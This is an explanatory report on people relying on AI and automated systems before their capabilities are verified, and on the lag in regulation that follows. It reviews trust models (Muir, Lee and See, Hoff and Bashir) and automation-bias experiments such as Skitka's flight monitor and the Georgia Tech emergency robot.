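# Reliance on AI systems before their capabilities are verified, and the lag in regulation

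## What it means to rely on a system before it is verified

Automated systems now advise people on which job applicants to interview, whom to lend money to and what a patient's scan shows, and in some places they make the decision without a person. Many of the newer ones are artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. People also get this kind of advice at school, at work and in private life from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write a reply to whatever a person types. Someone has to measure how often such a system is wrong, because nobody can tell by reading its code.

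People often begin to depend on an AI system before its capabilities have been measured. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two months later it had 100 million users, the fastest growth of any consumer application up to then, according to *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper. Two months gives outsiders very little time to test a system, and binding rules tend to come even later. Whether this order does harm is harder to judge than it looks, partly because people often don't distinguish between trusting a system, relying on it, and having good reason to do either, although one can occur without another.

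### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A person relies on a system when they act on its output or leave a task to it, whatever they feel about it. Reliance is therefore a behaviour that an observer can see and count, while trust is an attitude. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and most later researchers use this definition. Reliance can also be partial, as when a driver lets the car control its speed but keeps steering.

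Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. But trust does not determine reliance. In an example from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a bank customer may distrust an adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best choice available. People may also trust a system without relying on it. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) describes a driver who praises the car's navigation system but stays on the usual road in rush hour. Others have little choice but to rely on a system, because their employer has installed it or they have no time to do the work another way. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence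 also affect the decision.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated how willing they were to rely on an AI system and then made decisions with its advice. The ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with behaviour, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in how far people followed the advice. Participants who gave higher ratings also made less use of the evidence underlying the advice (a correlation of −0.29). It is unclear whether trust leads people to skip the evidence or reading the evidence makes them less trusting. Either way, a survey in which people say they distrust AI is a poor guide to how much they use it.

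Part of the confusion in the research comes from a rival definition. In a much-cited 1995 paper, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention and so a step closer to action than an attitude. Wisniewski and colleagues combine the two definitions. A person forms a view of what the system can do for them, weighs it against the risk they see in doing without it, and then forms an intention to use it or not. Workload or a badly configured machine can still stop an intention to use it from becoming use. Philosophers define trust differently. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) treats it as reliance plus a moral commitment, so nobody can trust what they do not rely on. Lee and See's definition is easier to work with, because researchers can ask about an attitude, record a behaviour and compare the two.

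Trustworthiness is a property of the system rather than the user. An international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". *Update Opacity* (2026) distinguishes it from reliability, treating correct functioning as one part of trustworthiness alongside privacy, accountability, transparency and human oversight. A program that reads X-rays accurately but leaks patients' names is reliable but untrustworthy. When people rely on a system before it is verified, reliability is the part that matters most, and users are badly placed to judge it. Wisniewski and colleagues observe that an individual generally does not know the true chances of gain and loss from using a system, only their own impression of them.

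### What a test can establish

Verification means measuring a system's performance on the task people use it for, by a method others can check. Independent evaluation is verification by someone other than the system's developer or seller. Much of what companies publish about their products meets neither definition, though it still has some value.

A developer's benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers on which a company scores its own system. It shows how a particular version scored under conditions the company chose, and it is a fair way to tell whether a new version improves on the old one. It is little guide to how the system will do on tasks outside the question set. Carson and colleagues give an example from earlier chatbots, now long out of date. OpenAI's own factual tests of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, showed gains over previous versions, with accuracy still below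 80 per cent in every category. A separate team then tested chatbots on something students and researchers actually wanted from them, references to scientific papers, and found errors in 30 to 90 per cent of the references, including some to papers that did not exist. The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks, but a user who had only the company's score would have had little indication of how often the references were wrong.

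An independent test removes the suspicion that the developer picked flattering questions or left out bad scores, but it usually still tests the system alone. In practice, the answers pass through a person, who may rephrase the question, notice a mistake or miss it. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) compares the two situations for assistants that look up documents before they answer. People working with an assistant did better than the assistants did alone, and the smaller models gained the most. A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was less accurate than one with 70 billion when tested alone, but the gap closed once people were using them. Participants still found the smaller model less reliable. A buyer who relied on either the scores for the model alone or users' impressions would therefore have paid extra for an accuracy advantage that disappeared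 in use.

Only a field trial measures what happens when people use the system in their real work. It compares their results with those of similar people who work without it. This is the most informative kind of test and the slowest, and its result holds for one workplace, one task and one version of the product. If the developer updates the software halfway through the trial, the result may be accurate only for a version that no longer exists.

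### Overreliance, underreliance and calibrated trust

Overreliance is accepting a system's wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting its right output. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user accepts 95 of the answers. At least 15 of the accepted answers must be wrong, because only 80 are right. The user's final accuracy depends on which five answers they rejected.

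| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Right answers rejected (underreliance) | Wrong answers rejected | User's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95, rejects only errors | 80 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 85% |
| Accepts 95, rejects at random | 76 | 19 | 4 | 1 | 77% |
| Accepts 95, rejects only right answers | 75 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 75% |
| Accepts 75, catches most errors | 70 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 85% |

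On yes-or-no questions, the user's final accuracy is the share of answers that are right and accepted plus the share that are wrong and rejected, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. On open questions, the user might replace one wrong answer with another. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if the system is right in a share *p* of cases and the user accepts a larger share *a*, the final accuracy must lie between *a* + *p* − 1 and 1 + *p* − *a*. If *p* is 80 per cent and *a* is 95 per cent, the range is 75 to 85 per cent. A perfect score is possible only if *a* equals *p* and the user accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one.

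The users in the top and bottom rows both end at 85 per cent accuracy, but the first accepted 15 wrong answers, while the second accepted only 5 and rejected 10 correct ones. That difference would matter a great deal to a hospital if the answers concerned drug doses, but the accuracy figure does not show it. Accuracy can also rise without any better judgement. A person who accepts half of the answers at random will be right 50 per cent of the time, and the same person accepting 95 per cent at random will be right 77 per cent of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on this subject and found that 16 of them reported the accuracy of final decisions, which cannot by itself show whether the reliance was appropriate.

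Even the full table omits what the user would have answered alone. Somebody who accepts 80 right answers may have known all 80 already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask participants to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise, and they count only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review follow this two-step design. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice at once because, they argue, many real decisions include no unaided first attempt, and people tend to cling to an answer once they have committed to it.

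A user with calibrated trust can still accept wrong answers. If a system is right 80 times in 100 and the user believes exactly that, the user is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which 20 answers are wrong. If the errors follow a pattern, the user may learn to spot them. If they do not, Schemmer and colleagues explain, the best policy is to accept everything when the system does better on average than the user would, and nothing when it does worse. When the system does better, a user who follows this policy will accept all 20 wrong answers, and each counts as overreliance even though the user acted sensibly. But the policy depends on the system's accuracy on the task and the user's own. Before verification, the user has to guess at least the system's accuracy, and people also misjudge their own. In the model that Wisniewski and colleagues propose, a driver with an accurate view of the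 navigation system can still follow it when they should not, because they underrate their own sense of direction.

### Four dates

To say that reliance came "before" verification, or that a rule came "late", one has to fix some dates. Four are enough for any system:

- **Release:** the day on which the public, or the first customers, can use it.
- **Widespread use:** the time by which a large number of the people or institutions who might use it do so.
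- **First independent evaluation:** the day on which someone other than the developer or seller publishes a verification of it.
- **First binding rule:** the day on which a legal rule for that kind of system begins to apply, which may be years after legislators adopt it.

The regulatory lag is the time between a system's widespread use and the first binding rule. From widespread use until the first independent evaluation, people rely on the system with no outside check on the seller's claims.

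The dates need not fall in the order listed. A new medicine normally goes through trials and needs a regulator's approval before anyone can sell it, so the rule comes first and widespread use last. Carson and colleagues draw a similar contrast between generative AI and the many consumer products whose makers must by law disclose risks and benefits. An independent evaluation may also appear while a product is still obscure, and customers may adopt the product later despite a poor result or without having heard of the evaluation. Their reliance is then not based on the evidence, even though the evidence came first. A legislature can also regulate a whole class of systems before anyone has tested a particular system in that class.

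Two of the dates require judgement. "Widespread" use has no natural threshold, and may mean a hundred million people for a chatbot but a few hundred hospitals for a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The date of the first rule depends on what counts as a rule. General law on negligence, discrimination or consumer protection applies to a new system from the day of its release, so counting it leaves almost no lag. The date above refers to rules for the particular kind of system, because those are the rules that can require testing before sale. Updates complicate this further, since a new version may make the last evaluation obsolete without changing the date of widespread use.

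### When early reliance is reasonable

People often rely on unverified things, and they are usually right to. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a word on the tip of their tongue will recognise it. A programmer who asks for a short piece of code can run it. In both cases a mistake does little harm and the user notices it quickly.

Whether it is worth checking a system's answers depends on how often they are wrong and how long checks and corrections take. If one answer in five is wrong, and a two-minute check catches any mistake, then checking wastes time when a mistake takes five minutes to fix, because skipping the check loses only one minute per answer on average. When a mistake takes an eight-hour working day to fix, the average loss is 96 minutes per answer, and checking is clearly worthwhile. People do seem to respond to such stakes. Raees and Papangelis report that users are less likely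 to accept advice uncritically when a wrong answer would hurt them, as with an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. But this calculation misleads when the mistake harms someone else. A lender who saves two minutes by not checking a credit score will probably never hear from the applicant whom the score wrongly excluded.

Speed of discovery also matters because the arithmetic needs an error rate. Users can learn that rate by using the tool if they find out at once whether each answer was right, but not if they never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants matched their reliance to the quality of an adviser over repeated conversations only when they got explicit feedback on whether their answers were right. Where participants were not already confident of the true answer,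 advisers who argued for a false claim did as well as those who argued for a true one. The paper suggests that these conditions may describe much of everyday AI use, and *RAG-Assistants* likewise notes that the correct answer is often unavailable at work. Long use of a system is therefore weak evidence that it works, unless the user had some way of finding out when it failed.

So the claim that people rely on AI too early must be about particular uses, those in which errors do serious damage or are slow to surface, and nobody outside the company has measured how common they are. The first question about these uses is how reliance gets ahead of verification, given that the people concerned often have good reason to be careful. The second is whether early reliance delays the rules, or whether they would have been late anyway because legislators are slow and face what policy writers call the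 evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until a technology is hard to change.

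## Theories of how trust forms without evidence

Much of the theory of trust in machines comes from studies of factory control rooms, where operators supervised mostly automatic machinery and could switch a pump to manual at any moment. Researchers wanted to know why some operators left the pump on automatic and others did not, and they first drew on studies of trust between people. Their models allow for a good deal of trust in a machine that has not yet done anything. Most people are dealing with such a machine when they first open a chatbot, or when their employer first installs a program that screens job applicants.

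### Muir's model

Bonnie Muir proposed in 1987 that people come to trust a machine much as they come to trust another person. Extensive research on the subject began at about the time of her model, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023). Lee, who repeated Muir's best-known experiment in the doctoral thesis *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), explains that Muir combined two older theories. The sociologist Bernard Barber had treated trust as a set of expectations, among them that the other party is competent and will put others' interests before its own where duty requires. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied close relationships, had described how such expectations change as two people get to know each other.

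Muir took a sequence of three stages from the second theory. An operator first learns that a machine is predictable, meaning that it behaves consistently in a given situation. With more experience, the operator comes to see the machine as a whole as dependable. Finally, after long experience, the operator develops faith, the expectation that the machine will cope with situations for which its past behaviour offers no guide.

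In a study published in 1996, Muir and Moray tested the sequence with a simulated dairy. Operators had to heat raw milk enough to pasteurise it without burning it, and they could run the pump by hand or leave it on automatic. Faith was the best predictor of their overall trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability, which was the reverse of the proposed order. Lee and See attributed this to the operators having a written description of what the automation was for but no history of its performance.

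The reversal may not be robust. When Lee rebuilt the dairy and reran the experiment, first with 12 male students and later with a group of engineering students, dependability was the best predictor at the start and at most later stages. These groups are too small to settle whether faith or dependability comes first. But predictability, which an operator can learn only by watching the machine work, did not come first in any of these experiments.

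### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See kept Muir's three ideas but did not treat them as stages. In their account, trust rests on three kinds of information, which may arrive in any order. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has done it so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. Muir's faith corresponds to purpose, and *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) traces performance to her predictability and process to her dependability.

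A new user often knows only a system's purpose. Lee and See point out that people use one kind of information about a system to infer another. For example, a personnel manager who reads in a brochure that a program "identifies promising candidates" may assume that it uses a sensible method and therefore picks good candidates. The manager has then formed an opinion of the program's performance based only on its stated purpose.

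Opinions of this kind may be hard to change. Studies of people suggest that trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on their reliable behaviour, and Lee and See think this helps explain why trust in automation is sometimes robust and sometimes not. They also warn against taking the comparison between people and machines too far, because a machine has no loyalty or goodwill. Trust in a machine's purpose is really trust in its designers, although users may credit the machine itself with intentions once it has human features such as speech.

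### Analytic, analogical and affective trust

Lee and See describe three ways in which people turn this information into trust. In the analytic way, people weigh the evidence, using accumulated experience to estimate how likely each outcome is. In the analogical way, they place the system in a familiar category and trust it as much as they trust other members of that category, or they rely on rules, reputation and gossip. In the affective way, they go by feeling, as when a system seems trustworthy or an unexpected response makes them uneasy. Lee and See argue that feeling has the most influence, and that it affects the other two more than they affect it. They note that expert decision makers seldom make conscious calculations or compare every alternative.

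None of this guarantees calibrated trust, and Lee and See add two finer measures of how well trust fits a system. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a person trusts a system that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time, their trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust reflects what each part of the system can do at a given time. If a chatbot summarises documents well but invents references, a user with one overall opinion of it lacks functional specificity, and a user whose opinion does not change after an update makes it worse lacks temporal specificity.

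Trust can form before anyone has seen a system perform, but calibration, resolution and specificity all describe how trust relates to what the system can do. Without any evidence of the system's capabilities, a person's trust can be well calibrated only by luck.

### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in Automation* (2015) reviewed 127 experiments published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as workload and perceived risk, and on the person's mood and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from knowledge of systems and has two parts. Initial learned trust draws on what a person knows before using a system, including the brand's reputation and experience of similar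 products. Dynamic learned trust changes during use, as the person sees how the system performs.

Only the last of these needs the system to do anything. The table applies the same test to Lee and See's categories.

| Model | Element | Can it operate before the user has seen the system perform? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and See: kinds of information | Performance | Only second-hand, through test results or other users' reports |
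| | Process | Yes, if someone explains how the system works |
| | Purpose | Yes, from a description |
| Lee and See: ways of forming trust | Analytic | Only with figures that someone else has collected |
| | Analogical | Yes, by comparison with familiar products or people |
| | Affective | Yes, from appearance and tone |
| Hoff and Bashir: layers | Dispositional | Yes |
| | Situational | Yes |
| | Learned, initial | Yes, from brand, reputation and similar systems |
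| | Learned, dynamic | No |

The layers are less separate than they look in the table. Lee observes that a user's view of a system's dependability, which Hoff and Bashir place in the dynamic layer, also depends partly on disposition. A trusting disposition doesn't necessarily lead to overreliance, either. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this needs more research.

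### How experience can fail to correct trust

Early trust may last longer than a first guess should, because whether use corrects it depends on what the user notices. In an example with invented numbers, a user who has never asked a chatbot anything expects 90 per cent of its answers to be right. This belief comes entirely from the chatbot's reputation, but the user holds it as if they had already seen nine right answers and one wrong one. From then on, the user adds each answer they judge right or wrong to the matching count and ignores any answer they have not judged. In statistical terms, the user is updating a beta distribution. The chatbot then gives five wrong answers in a row.

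| What the user does | Successes | Failures | Belief that the next answer will be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all five and finds the errors | 9 | 6 | 9/15 = 60% |
| Checks none | 9 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| Takes one persuasive answer for right and ignores the rest | 10 | 1 | 10/11 = 91% |
| Takes all five for right | 14 | 1 | 14/15 = 93% |

The chatbot behaves identically in every row, but the user in the last row trusts it more after five failures than before. The strength of the first impression matters too. A user who starts with 90 imagined successes and 10 imagined failures has the same initial belief of 90 per cent, but finding all five errors lowers it only to 86 per cent, because five failures count for little against a hundred trials. A strong reputation therefore raises initial trust and slows learning.

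Long use may not help either. Suppose the chatbot is right 60 times in 100, and the user recognises every right answer but only one in four of the wrong ones. After 100 answers the user has counted 90 successes, 30 of them unnoticed errors, and 10 failures. Adding these to the original nine successes and one failure gives 99 successes out of 110, or 90 per cent. Every further 100 answers would look the same, so the user would go on believing indefinitely that the chatbot is 90 per cent accurate.

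Lee and See say that such calculations are a useful guide to how much trust would be justified but may not describe how trust develops. Bad experiences tend to weigh more heavily than good ones. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust significantly, even if it made no difference to the plant's output. The trust of a real user who caught five errors might therefore fall well below 60 per cent. But users have to notice errors before their trust falls. Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, so people who start out trusting a system are less likely to see its failures.

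People don't use a system they distrust, so they may never find out that it has improved, especially if they can see what it does only while it is running. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust could lead one operator to turn on the automation and another to stay with manual control, after which the first operator's trust may grow while the second's declines.

### Fluency, brand and other people's use

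Fluent language is one of the cues people rely on heavily when they have no evidence of a system's ability. In a person, command of a subject's vocabulary is a fair sign of knowledge because it usually takes study to acquire. A language model can write fluently about any subject whether or not the content is correct, so fluency is a much weaker sign of knowledge in a model, but people still treat it as one. In Lee and See's terms, the user trusts by analogy, placing the chatbot in the category of knowledgeable people. Once people are using the system, fluency also makes wrong answers harder to recognise and more likely to be counted as successes.

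Lee and See warned almost two decades before ChatGPT that people could attribute human characteristics to a conversational computer and form false expectations of it. They drew partly on studies of web pages. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, a site's credibility depended heavily on features such as its speed of response, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Another study found that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Experiments with chatbots are needed to measure how much the wording of a reply affects reliance.

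People may also judge an untested product by others from the same brand. Someone who has had good results from a company's search engine, for example, may expect its medical chatbot to be good as well. This inference has some merit, because the two products may share engineers and the company has a reputation to protect. It is weakest when the new product does a different job.

Some of this trust depends on rules. Lee and See observe that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. People reason the same way when they assume that a product on sale must have passed a test. They are right about medicines, but the same reasoning leads them to trust untested products where no rule requires a test before sale.

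Other people's use is the third cue, and it can override direct experience. People usually respond more slowly to a warning system that gives false alarms, but in an experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. Widespread use is evidence of reliability only when the other users would have noticed failures. Suppose the user in the illustration sees ten colleagues using the chatbot and counts each as a success. The user's belief rises from 9/10 to 19/20, though none of the eleven may have checked any answers.

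### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley published an article that gave the field its terms for the consequences of misplaced trust. They defined use as an operator's own decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse corresponds closely to overreliance and disuse to underreliance, and Lee and See give examples of both. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and ran aground without the crew intervening. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the machines' potential benefits.

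Abuse occurs when designers automate a task, or managers install the automation, without proper regard for how the people working with it will perform. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic program and leave its doctors no time to question the results. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can lead operators to misuse or disuse automation, so a mistake that looks like one doctor's excessive trust may have begun with the hospital's decision to buy the program. Theories of individual trust explain that decision only to the extent that the buyers also relied on fluency, brand and the number of other hospitals using the product.

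### How much of reliance does trust explain?

Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Lee and See report that an equation that tracked changes in operators' trust over time accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variation in their reliance. In the AI-advice experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the figure was 18 per cent. These results are not directly comparable, because the first come from repeated decisions by operators of a simulated plant and the second from a single rating of willingness to rely. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that results from control rooms hold for AI.

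Reliance on automation depends partly on people's confidence in themselves, as well as their trust in the automation. Operators with low trust in the automation and high self-confidence tend to take manual control, while those with low self-confidence tend to leave control to the automation. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. In another study, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

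A heavy workload can make people more or less likely to rely on automation. A busy person may hand a task over because they have no time to do it, or may do it by hand because setting up the automation takes too long. Workload also affects how well people monitor a system after handing over a task, and experiments with automated aids have measured this effect in detail.

People whose employer requires them to use a system will rely on it however much or little they trust it. Trust may still affect how carefully they look at the output, if the link that Muir and Moray found between trust and monitoring holds in offices. The number of people who use a system at work is therefore a poor measure of their trust in it, and a better one would be how often they check or overrule it.

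### How dependence outlasts trust

Wisniewski and colleagues propose a model in which people weigh a system against doing without it. If people do this, their reliance on the system can grow while their trust in it stays the same or falls, as long as the alternative gets worse.

Loss of skill is one way the alternative gets worse. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers typically automate the routine work and leave the operator to deal with abnormal conditions. The operator then gets no practice at the routine work but must take over when something goes wrong, and so needs more training than before.

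Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clerk classifies 85 per cent of claims correctly by hand and a program classifies 80 per cent correctly, so the clerk does better without it. The employer requires the clerk to use the program, and after two years the clerk's unaided accuracy has fallen to 70 per cent. If the employer then makes the program optional, the clerk will do better to keep using it, even though it is no more accurate than before and the clerk knows it gets one claim in five wrong.

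Organisations lose their alternatives in a similar way. Lee and See describe trust as a substitute for supervision where direct observation is impractical, one that lets an organisation replace fixed procedures and reporting lines with expectations about what others will achieve. This can make the organisation quicker and more adaptable. But if the expectations concern an unverified system, the organisation may remove the supervision that would have exposed its errors. It may then redesign the work around the system by moving experienced staff elsewhere, promising customers faster answers and closing the old database. If an evaluation then persuades every manager that the system is poor, they may still keep it because they have no fallback. Lawmakers later face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

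Losing a skill does little harm if the system that replaces it works. Few people regret being slow at long division, because calculators are accurate and easy to test. Depending on an unverified system is riskier, because nobody knows how often it fails and the people who could have taken over may no longer be able to. It is therefore more useful to test a system before reorganising work around it than afterwards, when the organisation may not be able to act on a bad result.

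## Experiments with automated aids

Psychologists studied how people use fallible machines decades before chatbots existed. In a typical experiment, participants do a simple task with an aid that is usually right, and the researchers decide in advance when it will fail. Because the researchers know the correct answer on every trial, they can count how often people follow a wrong prompt or ignore a right one, which is rarely possible in a workplace.

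### Trust weighed against self-confidence

John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reported four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant much like Muir's. (Lee later co-wrote Lee and See; a different Lee reran Muir's experiment.) He and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published the main results in 1992 and 1994. Operators could leave each of three controllers on automatic or do its job by hand. They rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their manual control while Lee introduced faults into the plant.

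In the first experiment, the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. The second tested whether trust and self-confidence together could predict how much operators used the automation. In simplified form, the model was:

*A*(*t*) = φ × *A*(*t* − 1) + β × [*T*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)] + *b* + *e*(*t*)

Here *A*(*t*) is the share of trial *t* for which the operator leaves a controller on automatic, *T* is trust in the controller, and *C* is confidence in manual control. The term *b* is the operator's leaning towards automatic or manual control, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient φ measures habit, and β measures how strongly the gap between trust and self-confidence affects use.

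As an invented example, suppose φ is 0.6, β is 5 percentage points, and a fault lowers trust by two points for one trial only. Use of the automation falls by 10 percentage points on that trial. It is still 6 percentage points lower on the next trial and 3.6 lower on the one after, although trust has already recovered.

Lee and See's figure of 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in use comes from this model. Trust alone does not account for it, because the model also includes self-confidence and personal leanings. Lee's third experiment produced similar results with different faults, and the personal leanings matched people's general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it, which agrees with what Muir and Moray found.

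These operators had good conditions for learning, because they could see how the plant was running and try manual control whenever they liked. People who supervise an aid while doing something else have a harder job, because its failures are easier to miss.

### Missed events and false prompts

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a flight-monitoring task they had designed to measure automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

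Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long, included 100 events in total. The monitor prompted correctly for 88 of them, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

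An error of omission is a failure to respond because the aid gave no prompt. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). An error of commission is following a wrong instruction. Students made this error on an average of 3.92 of six occasions (65 per cent), and almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

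The students with the monitor did better overall, which accounts of the experiment often omit. The two middle rows below are calculated from Skitka's totals and error counts.

| What the monitor did | Number of events | Average correct responses without the monitor | Average correct responses with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
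| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The monitor failed on 12 events in 100. Students gave about 11 more correct responses with it on the events where it worked, and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed. If they had behaved the same way however often it failed, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about 20 events in 100. Somebody who buys an aid before anyone has verified it doesn't know whether it fails too often to help.

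The students underrated the monitor but still followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions. On average, they estimated that it detected events 81 per cent of the time and gave correct instructions 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. A researcher who had only these ratings might have expected underreliance. Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the task made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They reported this feeling after the trials, though, so some may have been excusing mistakes they had noticed.

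Skitka's team then tested ways to reduce these errors in an experiment with 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the monitor. Neither working in pairs nor the reminder reduced errors, and neither did telling students in training that they must check every instruction. Students whose training explained the two types of error and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made just as many omission errors. This is discouraging for any organisation that relies on a member of staff to check a faulty system.

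Airline pilots have made the same kind of error as the inexperienced students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire, yet nearly all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Pilots' questionnaire answers are therefore a poor guide to how they act when a warning appears.

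### Trust before and after the first error

In three studies published in 2003, Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues examined how much people initially trust an automated aid. Students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted.

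Researchers call the initial belief a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that a machine, unlike a colleague, will work almost flawlessly. Someone with this expectation learns more from one error than someone who expected errors all along, which may be why a few mistakes did so much damage.

Trust lost when an automated system reaches its limits may recover. In a driving-simulator experiment published in 2019, 31 people supervised a highly automated car on a motorway while playing Tetris on a tablet, and repeatedly rated their trust in the car on a seven-point scale. Before they had driven it, their average rating was 4.6, above the midpoint. When the car later reached a limit of its abilities and signalled that the driver must take control (a takeover request), trust dipped and then recovered.

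For about half of the participants, the car later malfunctioned and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, then returned to 5.7 by the next rating. At the end of the main part of the drive, they trusted the car about as much as participants who had seen no malfunction. A further takeover request then lowered trust in both groups, which had not recovered by the last rating.

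The researchers repeated the experiment with 47 people, telling some of them in advance what could cause a malfunction and having them experience one during practice. These participants' trust did not fall significantly when the car malfunctioned during the main drive, and the warning had not significantly lowered their trust beforehand. With 11 to 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

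The quick recovery doesn't prove that people trusted the car too much, because one harmless malfunction in an otherwise faultless drive should only slightly lower a careful person's estimate of its reliability. The effect of explanations is more worrying, because in Dzindolet's studies they preserved trust whether or not the aid deserved it. A company that honestly explains why its product sometimes makes mistakes may also be teaching customers to overlook them.

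### The emergency robot

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied whether people would follow a robot out of a burning building after seeing it fail. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

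The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they found the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. Robinette had expected people to ignore the robot if it had already failed. Georgia Tech announced that all of the volunteers followed it, but Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 followed its directions, two waited beside it for more instructions, and three left through the marked exit.

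Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. They note that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes.

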